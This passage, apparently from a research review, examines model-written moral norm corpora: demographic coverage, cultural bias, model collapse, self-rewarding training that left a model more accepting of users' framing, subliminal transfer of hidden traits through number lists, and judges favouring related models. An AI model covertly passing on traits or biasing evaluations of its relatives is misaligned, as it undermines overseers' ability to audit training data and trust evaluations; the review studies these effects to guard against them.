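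The researchers then compared groups on eight characteristics, including age, gender, race, politics and religion, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. Before the correction, men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective (p = 0.021), and straight people were less likely to (p = 0.029). With 32 tests, however, one or two p-values should fall below 0.05 by chance alone.

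Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, because the study may have been unable to detect it. Some of the groups were very small:

| Group | People | Average agreement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 168 | 80.5% | 3.1 points |
| Black | 115 | 81.7% | 3.6 points |
| Asian | 61 | 82.6% | 4.9 points |
| Hispanic | 34 | 76.8% | 7.4 points |
| Native American | 8 | 81.1% | 14.8 points |
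| Middle Eastern | 2 | 71.6% | 45.4 points |

By these standard errors, Hispanic respondents' true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 19 points below white respondents' to 12 points above it. The true margins are probably narrower, because the published errors are what one would get if each person had answered only one question, and each answered about 50. But there were only two Middle Eastern respondents, too few to tell us much about Middle Eastern Americans however many questions they answered.

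The tests also compared each group's average agreement over all the entries, which can hide disagreement about particular ones. Two groups can have the same average even if each accepts entries that the other rejects. Something like this seems to have happened with liberals, who agreed 82.6% of the time overall, and conservatives, who agreed 80.0%. One entry opposes giving people things for free because they should earn what they receive. Eight of nine conservatives agreed with it, but only four of 16 liberals did. Another supports sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, when federal law made it a crime to help people escape slavery, and cites a duty to protect life. Sixteen of 17 liberals agreed with it, but only seven of 17 conservatives did.

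Sorensen and colleagues picked these examples because they showed the largest splits among 683 entries, so chance must have exaggerated some of the splits. To find out which splits are real, they would need many more people to judge each entry.

Even a precise finding of equal agreement would not show that the corpus represents every group equally. Respondents could only accept or reject what GPT-4 had written, and people can agree with considerations they would never have raised. Someone who objects to lying mainly because God forbids it can still agree that honesty counts against the lie and that the friend's well-being counts for it. The study would then record full agreement with a list that leaves out her main reason.

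GPT-4's cautious wording also makes agreement easy. Everyone who saw the entry about firing Mike agreed that if he broke company policy, management has a duty to act, which may include firing him. Someone who wants Mike to keep his job can accept that.

Comparing GPT-4's list with lists that people from each group wrote beforehand would come closer to measuring representation. Researchers would also need to ask how much each consideration matters to the group, since a list that gives equal space to a group's most and least important values still misrepresents the group.

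### Which people do the models resemble?

Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, asked 11 models, including GPT-4o (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) and Llama 3.1 405B (2024), how many people would probably agree with each of 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101. These were the rules for which 50 crowdworkers had already answered the same question. The corpus's creators supplied the age, income and other details of the 100 crowdworkers involved.

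The answers fall into five ordered bands, from almost nobody to nearly everybody. For each rule, the researchers counted how many bands separated the model's answer from the most common answer in a demographic group, then averaged this distance over the rules. For example, if most women chose "75–90%" and the model chose "50%", the distance would be 1.

All 11 models were closest to people who had never married and had no children. Nine were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. Eight were closest to those earning $75,000 to $100,000, but Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o were closest to those earning less than $30,000. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models align with younger, wealthier adults. The models are consistent on age, but the three exceptions weaken the claim about wealth. Gender showed no pattern, with six models closest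 to women and five to men.

A model will always have a nearest group, even if the groups barely differ, so these counts don't measure how large the bias is. They also concern people's guesses about what others think, not their own morals. A model whose answers are closest to those of people in their twenties may therefore match their beliefs about society but not their values.

The groups' answers were also an inconsistent benchmark, since the 100 annotators agreed with one another no more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.03). The models agreed with one another slightly more, with an alpha of 0.11 to 0.16 depending on the prompt, and Galarnyk and colleagues warn that such uniformity may leave out minority perceptions. Prompt formatting also made a big difference to how closely the models matched the annotators. GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) was on average 1.8 bands from the annotators'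 most common answer when the prompt only listed the options, but 0.6 when it described them in a table. Adding descriptions without a table moved Llama 3.1 8B (2024) from 0.8 bands away to 2.5.

### Predicting the average American

There is a strong case for using models to record what Americans in general find acceptable. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios that combine 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. A group of 555 Americans, balanced by gender, age, politics and education, had each rated the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9. Each scenario had about 40 ratings.

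GPT-4.5 (2025) had no access to these ratings. The researchers asked it five times to estimate the average for each scenario. Its predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios (R² = 0.89) and were off by 0.68 points on average. None of the 555 participants gave ratings that close to the average. When the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's answers to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, two participants were closer to the average than the model. In a second study, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (all 2025) were each closer to the average than at least 98% of the participants, or at least 96% after rounding.

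The comparison favours the models because they predicted an average rating, while the people gave their own. Someone who sees nothing wrong with crying on a bus may know that others do. Strimling and colleagues answer that when people call something inappropriate, they are mostly reporting a shared standard as they understand it, so each rating is also an estimate of the norm. They suggest giving people the prediction task as well, which would show whether the difference in tasks gave the models an advantage.

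Individual people are also easy to beat at this. The published margins of error imply that ratings of a typical scenario have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If so, the average of six or seven randomly chosen participants would be about as accurate as GPT-4.5. Matching that average is impressive for a model that costs far less than seven people, but it is less impressive than beating all 555 participants sounds.

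The result still matters for corpora like Social Chemistry 101, where a single worker usually guessed how many people would agree with a rule. GPT-4.5 could probably have made better guesses for the United States. But it couldn't have shown who disagrees, because an average of 4.5 can mean that everyone finds a behaviour middling or that half the country approves of it and half disapproves.

### Why pooling models doesn't cancel the errors

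When 40 people rate a scenario, many of their individual quirks cancel out. Models' errors cancel less, because different models tend to make the same ones. People rated reading in church 6.4, perhaps because they pictured hymns and scripture. GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, and the predictions from Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also too low. All four models' predictions were too low for mumbling at the movies, which Strimling and colleagues suggest is the considerate way to talk there, and too high for kissing.

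Over all the scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of 0.49. If n models are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging their answers changes the typical size of the error by a factor of

√((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

Pooling four models with unrelated errors would halve the error, a factor of 0.5. With r = 0.49, the factor is 0.79, a reduction of only 21%. As n grows, the factor approaches √r, or 0.70, so even a thousand such models would leave 70% of the original error. A corpus that several models write or check together would contain these shared mistakes, and the models' agreement would make the mistakes look like facts.

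### Asking a model to speak for a group

A model can be prompted to imitate a particular kind of person, which seems a cheap way to add viewpoints that its default answers lack. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 participants and four models, including GPT-4 (2023), across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability in the United States.

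Researchers collected answers from members of each identity group, from outsiders imitating a member, and from models told to answer as one. They then used six measures to compare the models' answers with those of the two human groups. On what it is like to have a given identity in American society, the models resembled outsiders significantly more than members in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 of 24 for non-binary people. On topics where identity is relevant but doesn't determine the answer, such as immigration, they did so in 27 of 48 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 32 of 48 for non-binary people. When told to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the faces at the border.

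Wang and colleagues attribute this to how models learn: most text doesn't identify its author, and when the words "a blind person" appear, the writer is often sighted. The models also sounded like outsiders when they answered as white people, in 23 of 24 comparisons, perhaps because white Americans seldom mention their own race and others do. When the researchers replaced the label "Black man" with a name that suggests that identity, such as Darnell Pierre, the answers often came closer to those of actual group members but still differed from them.

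The second problem is flattening, in which a model's answers for a group are nearly identical, although the group's members differ. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely text. That can't be the whole explanation because, as in distillation, the best score goes to a model whose probabilities match those in its training data. A perfectly trained model would therefore give a minority's answer as often as it appears in the training text. The lost variety must come partly from imperfect training, from tuning, or from how researchers sample the answers. Consistent with this, flattening lessened but didn't disappear when Wang and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose unlikely words more often.

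These models date from 2023, and the paper does not cover models trained in other ways, such as on text labelled with its author's identity. But the problem of outsiders' text also affects a generated corpus. A prompt for "values a blind person may hold" could produce a list that sighted raters find entirely reasonable.

### Norms from other countries

To compare norms written by people and by a model, Liu and colleagues took 20 film plots each from China, India, Iran and the United States and had people from each country write rules of thumb that their culture would accept. GPT-4o (2024) wrote rules for the same plots, with and without an instruction to answer as someone from that culture. Other people from each country then rated all the rules.

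They found GPT-4o's rules about as accurate as the human ones, except for China, where the human rules scored 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale. But GPT-4o's rules were less specific to the culture. This may partly explain their high accuracy, since a rule that people everywhere accept is easy to get right. Naming the culture in the prompt gave no clear improvement.

The human-written rules also contained more stereotypes, and rules rated more stereotypical tended to be rated more culturally specific (a correlation of 0.46). Filtering out every stereotypical rule may therefore remove much of what distinguishes one culture from another. The procedure may have encouraged stereotypes, because the writers mostly lived in English-speaking countries and began by looking at pictures of flags, festivals and icons from their culture.

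GPT-4o avoided a stereotype about Chinese attitudes to work when it wrote norms, but relied on it when it predicted ratings. When Liu and colleagues asked it how a Chinese person would rate the rule "It is bad to work all of the time", its most likely answer was disagreement, whereas actual Chinese raters moderately agreed. A project that uses a model to label norms by country may therefore reintroduce stereotypes that the same model would not write.

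A larger test suggests that newer models still do not distinguish well between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 everyday scenarios. They asked GPT-5 (2025) and three models from 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to estimate each society's average rating.

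The models predicted differences between societies that were 43% to 49% as large as the real ones. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a given scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary behaviours such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences over behaviour that some consider vulgar.

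The survey is an imperfect standard because about 70% of respondents were students and the samples weren't nationally representative. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 about students specifically, the average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

Both studies also tested models with prompts that named no country. GPT-4o's default ratings of norms were closest to those it gave as an American and furthest from those it gave as a Chinese person. In the larger study, three of the four models gave default answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But the defaults were not especially close to what Americans said in the survey. When Eriksson and colleagues compared the defaults with the survey answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies.

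A corpus written by American crowdworkers is not a reliable source on Algerian norms, and its users can learn this from the description of the workers. A language model will write norms for Algeria as readily as for Ohio, and users can't tell from the entries which are less reliable.

### Does it help to use the local language?

A prompt in the local language might bring out knowledge that an English one doesn't, because people write about their own customs mostly in their own language. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues got worse results with translated prompts than with English ones. Eriksson and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly, using the survey's translations for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The average correlation with the survey rose by 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the model, and the predicted differences between societies grew, though they were still too small.

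The researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages to see whether the added differences were real. The added differences matched the survey better than before in two models, but not in the other two.

Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia is a cleaner test, because people in both countries answered the same questionnaire in Arabic. Their answers differed, but none of the four models reproduced the difference, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

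## What happens when models learn from and are judged by their own moral outputs?

Suppose a model writes a false norm about Algeria. Another model can learn it from the corpus, the first can approve it when asked to check its own work, and a crowdworker who pastes the question into a chatbot can approve it again. Circularity means using a model's own output, or a related model's, to train, filter or evaluate it. It can arise at four points:

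| Where | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model learns from norms that it or a relative wrote | Fung and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on norms that GPT-3 had written for NormSage |
| Filtering | A model decides which of its own norms to keep | GPT-3 checked NormSage's norms, and ranked them less well than a smaller model that hadn't written them |
| Testing | A model faces test items from its own family | Sorensen and colleagues scored Kaleido on recognizing entries by GPT-4, its teacher |
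| Human rating | People hired for their own answers ask a model | Schaeffer and colleagues discarded crowdsourced answers that they suspected models had written |

Kaleido was trained on entries written by GPT-4, in a single pass from teacher model to student model. The process becomes a loop if somebody uses Kaleido, or a later model whose web training data included ValuePrism, to write the next corpus.

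Most of the evidence about these loops comes from other tasks. Studies of repeated training used encyclopedia articles, children's stories and photographs of faces, and studies of inherited traits used lists of numbers. The NormSage and Kaleido results do concern norms and values, as does a 2026 experiment in which a model graded its own moral arguments.

### How repeated training loses rare views

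Imagine a model that mentions a certain value in 0.5% of its outputs. The chance that the value is missing from a sample of M outputs is

(1 − q)^M

where q is the value's share. For q = 0.005 and M = 200, this is 37%. A model trained only on that sample cannot recover the value, because nothing in the sample shows that it exists. No later model trained only on that model's output can recover it either. A value with a share of 20% would practically never go missing from such a sample.

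Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, followed this process over many generations and called it model collapse. Rare items disappear early, and later the output shrinks towards a narrow range that bears little resemblance to the original. This happens even if every model perfectly reproduces the shares in its training sample. If each generation writes 200 entries and the next learns only from those, the chance that our value has vanished grows like this:

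| Generations | Chance that the value is gone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

Eventually only one value remains. Each value's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so ours has a 0.5% chance.

Real corpora are much larger. A value with a share of 0.5% would appear about 490 times among the 97,700 values in ValuePrism, so only values with a share near one in 100,000 are at risk of dropping out by chance. But a value can be common in one kind of situation and rare overall. For example, a duty that matters only at funerals in one region might appear in only two or three entries.

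Models also don't reproduce the shares perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues list two further sources of error: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best fit. These errors can consistently favor some values over others, as when models mention autonomy four times as often as people do. If each generation mentioned our example value half as often as the one before, its share would fall from 0.5% to 0.016% in five generations, however large the samples were.

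In their language experiment, the researchers trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage, and those continuations became the training set for the next generation of the model. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the original model wrote about architecture, though inaccurately. The ninth generation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

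The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. This discarded more unusual text at every step than chance alone would have. A project that samples its norms more freely should lose variety more slowly.

Shumailov and colleagues argue that rare events are often relevant to marginalized groups, so losing them would be unfair. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites a later argument that marginalized communities may suffer the loss earlier and more severely. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites later evidence that feedback loops harm the representation of minority groups most. Minority moral views would plausibly be lost too, but that is an inference from other data.

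### Does keeping the human data prevent this?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most of these studies discard the old data in every round, whereas in practice data accumulate. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Performance on the original stories got worse with every round when each model's stories replaced the previous set, but stayed the same or improved when the new stories were added to the old ones.

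The researchers also replaced the data with entirely generated sets that grew as fast as the accumulated ones. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so a larger training set wasn't the whole explanation.

The mathematics of simplified linear models shows why. If new data replace old data, every round adds the same amount of error. If the replacement sets grow, round i adds 1/i of that amount. If data accumulate, the new text in round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its errors have 1/i of the influence and add at most 1/i² to the squared error. The table shows the total error as a multiple of the error from one round:

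| Rounds | Replace | Replace with growing sets | Accumulate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

For norms, this means a project should keep its human-written entries in the training data alongside whatever models add. But the result comes from language models with at most 125 million parameters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also wrote the "original" stories, so the experiment shows the benefit of a fixed starting point, not of human writing as such.

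The result's main limitation for this subject is that it concerns average error, and a model can do well on average while losing something that few examples contain. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw this when they trained image models on photographs of faces. Even with accumulated data, the later models no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories, though they still varied features such as gender.

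Accumulation also dilutes values that only the human entries mention. If one of 200 human entries mentions a value and the models never do, its share falls from 0.5% to 0.05% after nine generated sets of the same size are added. Keeping the human entries also can't recover views that their writers left out, such as any custom that the 137 workers on Social Chemistry 101 never recorded.

### A model that rewards its own moral arguments

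De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether a model can improve its moral judgment by grading itself. They reasoned that a model that argues better should also judge better. Their model was the 4B version of Gemma-4, a small model from Google. Training worked as follows:

1. A larger Gemma-4 model, with 31 billion parameters, extracted 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, nearly half of them from *Les Misérables*. It wrote each pair of conflicting duties as logical formulas, and a program confirmed for 156 dilemmas that a person could fulfil either duty but not both.
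2. The small model argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and wrote eight arguments each time.
3. The same model compared the eight arguments in pairs and chose the better one. It saw each pair in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
4. Training made arguments like the winners more probable. The judge changed along with the writer, because they were the same model.

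The researchers first tested the small model that served as the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and rated. When it chose the same argument regardless of the order in which the two were presented, it matched the human ratings 78.5% of the time, close to the larger model's 80.4%. But the small model left a third of the pairs undecided, compared with a tenth for the larger one.

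They then tested the trained model on three sets of questions from outside the training data: ambiguous moral choices, everyday advice posts, and fables.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
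| Gives advice indirectly | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Chooses the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and more direct, but its judgment did not improve. It still took the narrator's side in nearly half of the advice posts even when the researchers told the story from the other side. It accepted the user's premises slightly more often and understood fables slightly less well.

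The model's style shifted toward what it had rewarded. "Must" and "should" became more common, "because" and "though" became rarer, and sentences got shorter. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach them, and that the easiest premise to use is the one in the user's question.

The model itself scored two of the five measures, framing and indirectness, so they are circular as well. In the larger Gemma-4 model's scores for the same answers, framing acceptance rose from 54.3% to 58.6%. Both models' scores move in the same direction, but their levels differ tenfold, so we can't take the 5.2% figure literally. The argument doesn't depend on these two measures, and the other three need no judge.

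Consistency was also easy to get without training. With four well-chosen examples in its prompt, the untrained model changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time. It sided with the narrator less often (26.8%), but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

In another run, the researchers replaced the novels with dilemmas that a model had written. Consistency improved about as much as it had with the novels, but the model sided with the narrator 4.6 points more often. This difference is weak evidence against generated dilemmas, because the model also sided with the narrator 3.7 points more often in a third run, which kept the novels and changed a training setting. The researchers did each run only once.

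They also had no run with a separate, fixed judge, so the damage may come from rewarding good arguments in general rather than from the model judging itself.

Self-reward also differs from training on a generated norm corpus, where a model imitates every entry, including those that no judge would have preferred. In self-reward, training reinforces the outputs the model itself prefers, so a small preference for "must" can grow with every step. The experiment shows that a model can give more stable moral answers without giving better ones, so stable answers are weak evidence that a corpus has taught a model anything about morals. It doesn't show that a model trained on ValuePrism would become overconfident or easily led.

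### Inherited traits

A student model can also pick up a trait that its training text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They delete any answer that contains more than numbers and train a student on the rest. The student then says "cat" more often than before this training when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model.

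Nief and colleagues found that, in models they could inspect, the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it leaves the model's original weights fixed and adds a small adjustment to them. The trait transfers weakly or not at all if the adjustment is too small or too large, and it does not transfer when the researchers train all of the model's weights.

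Context matters too. In one setting, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%, when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training examples. Without that instruction, it mentioned them in 12.9%. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so these findings may not explain the results for GPT-4o.

The experiments involved favourite animals, trees and bands, so they don't show whether the effect extends to moral values. In a generated norm corpus, a student could pick up a teacher's preferences in a more obvious way, because the entries name the values openly. If the effect did carry over, deleting every entry that mentions a value might not stop a student from inheriting the teacher's preference for it.

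### Judges that favour their relatives

*Preference leakage* is a model judge's bias towards student models trained on data that a related model wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) considers three relationships between the writer and the judge: they are the same model, one inherits from the other, or they belong to the same family. It finds the bias across several models and benchmarks, and describes it as harder to detect than other known biases of model judges.

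The finding does not come from moral questions in particular, but the same setup is easy to create with a norm corpus. If GPT-4 had judged Kaleido's lists against those of a model trained on human-written values, it would have been judging a model trained on its own outputs. Kaleido's lists could have won because they sound like GPT-4 rather than because people find them more complete. Sorensen and colleagues avoided this by asking crowdworkers to compare the lists, which works as long as the crowdworkers make the comparisons themselves.

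### How many crowdworkers use models?

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) to summarize medical abstracts and estimated how many of the 46 summaries came from a model (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) studied the same kind of task and tried to discourage workers from using models.

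Later work looked at surveys. Stanford's business school describes a study that asked roughly 800 users of the platform Prolific about their habits. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey on Prolific and MTurk about drones and privacy, and recorded what participants typed and pasted. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study that used Prolific's own detector to look for chatbots that had completed whole surveys.

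| Date | People | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | MTurk workers writing summaries | 33–46% | Summaries that a detector attributed to a model |
| 2023 | Crowdworkers writing summaries | About 30% | Estimated use when nobody discouraged it |
| By 2025 | Prolific users | About a third | People who admit to using a model at least sometimes |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific participants | Under 10% | Suspected help with at least one written answer |
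| July–August 2025 | MTurk participants | Over 80% | Suspected help with at least one written answer |
| April 2026 (published) | Participants from 12 survey companies | Under 1% | Responses probably not written by a human |
| April 2026 (published) | MTurk participants | About 16% | Responses probably not written by a human |

Each of these figures counts something different, so they don't form a trend. A person who asks a chatbot to polish one answer counts towards the 80% but probably not towards the 16%. The flagged responses in the 2026 study were also inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which led its lead author to suspect scripted bots rather than modern chatbots. The clearest pattern is that MTurk did far worse than other platforms in both studies that compared them.

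### How well does detection work?

General detectors did poorly on short texts. When Veselovsky and colleagues gave the commercial detector GPTZero ten summaries by ChatGPT, it identified six. Their own detector, trained on summaries of the same abstracts, was right 97% to 99% of the time. But it was trained on a single task and the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so a project on norms would have to train a new detector on norms that people wrote before chatbots became common.

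Prolific's detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people. Retraction Watch notes that Prolific paid for the study and that outsiders can't examine the tool. Even if the results are accurate, finding no false alarms in 124 human surveys is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%, so false alarms could account for all of the responses flagged at the 12 companies.

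Xu and Malkin found that copying and pasting was a relatively reliable sign that an answer came from a model, but they could not confirm which answers actually came from one. Most of these estimates have the same problem.

Researchers mostly rely on their own impressions to spot crowdworker answers that were written by models. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers from models, usually because of the style or because the worker finished unusually fast. Only five of the 44 used an automatic detector, and six kept such answers in their data without special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection isn't yet feasible.

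Crowdworkers wrote the norms in Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus before ChatGPT existed. ValuePrism's raters began work in mid-2023 at the earliest, when many MTurk workers were already using language models. The raters mostly ticked boxes, so the rates of model use found among workers writing summaries may not apply to them. Ticked boxes also leave no writing style to examine for signs of model use.

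Such a check would be weaker even if only some raters used models. Suppose three raters judge each entry, a rater who reads the entries notices half of the bad ones, and some raters instead give the job to a chatbot that approves everything.

| Raters who use the chatbot | Bad entries that at least one rater catches |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| 30% | 73% |
| 80% | 27% |

The numbers are invented, but the approval rate would look better in each row than in the one above it.

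### What breaks each loop

To counter the effects of training on model outputs, projects can keep their human-written entries in every round, label each entry as human- or model-written, and pay for new human entries where they have too few. They should also count rare values after each round, because average error can stay flat while those values disappear. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* proposes a suitable warning sign, the chance that a model's coverage of a rare category will fall below a set fraction of its original level.

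A model that filters norms should be unrelated to the one that wrote them. This prevents a model from approving its own phrasing, but the filter can still pass mistakes that most models share. West and colleagues used a stronger safeguard by training their critic on human judgments.

People or an unrelated model can write the test items, and fixed answers can replace a judge where the question allows it. Checking whether a model's answer changes when the options are reordered also needs no judge, but it measures only consistency. Where a judge is necessary, comparing its verdicts with human labels can show whether it favours models related to it.

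Whether raters answer for themselves depends partly on where researchers recruit them and what they ask of them. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and detected no use. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, asking workers not to use models and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. Such measures can have drawbacks. Summaries by workers who had been asked not to use a model contained fewer of the essential keywords, and disabling copy and paste on MTurk lowered the quality of Xu and Malkin's data.

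Keystroke records help when people write norms, but are of little use when they only tick boxes. Decoys can expose careless answers from both people and chatbots. However, a strong chatbot may reject every decoy, and its approval of the remaining entries would not show that any person agrees with them.
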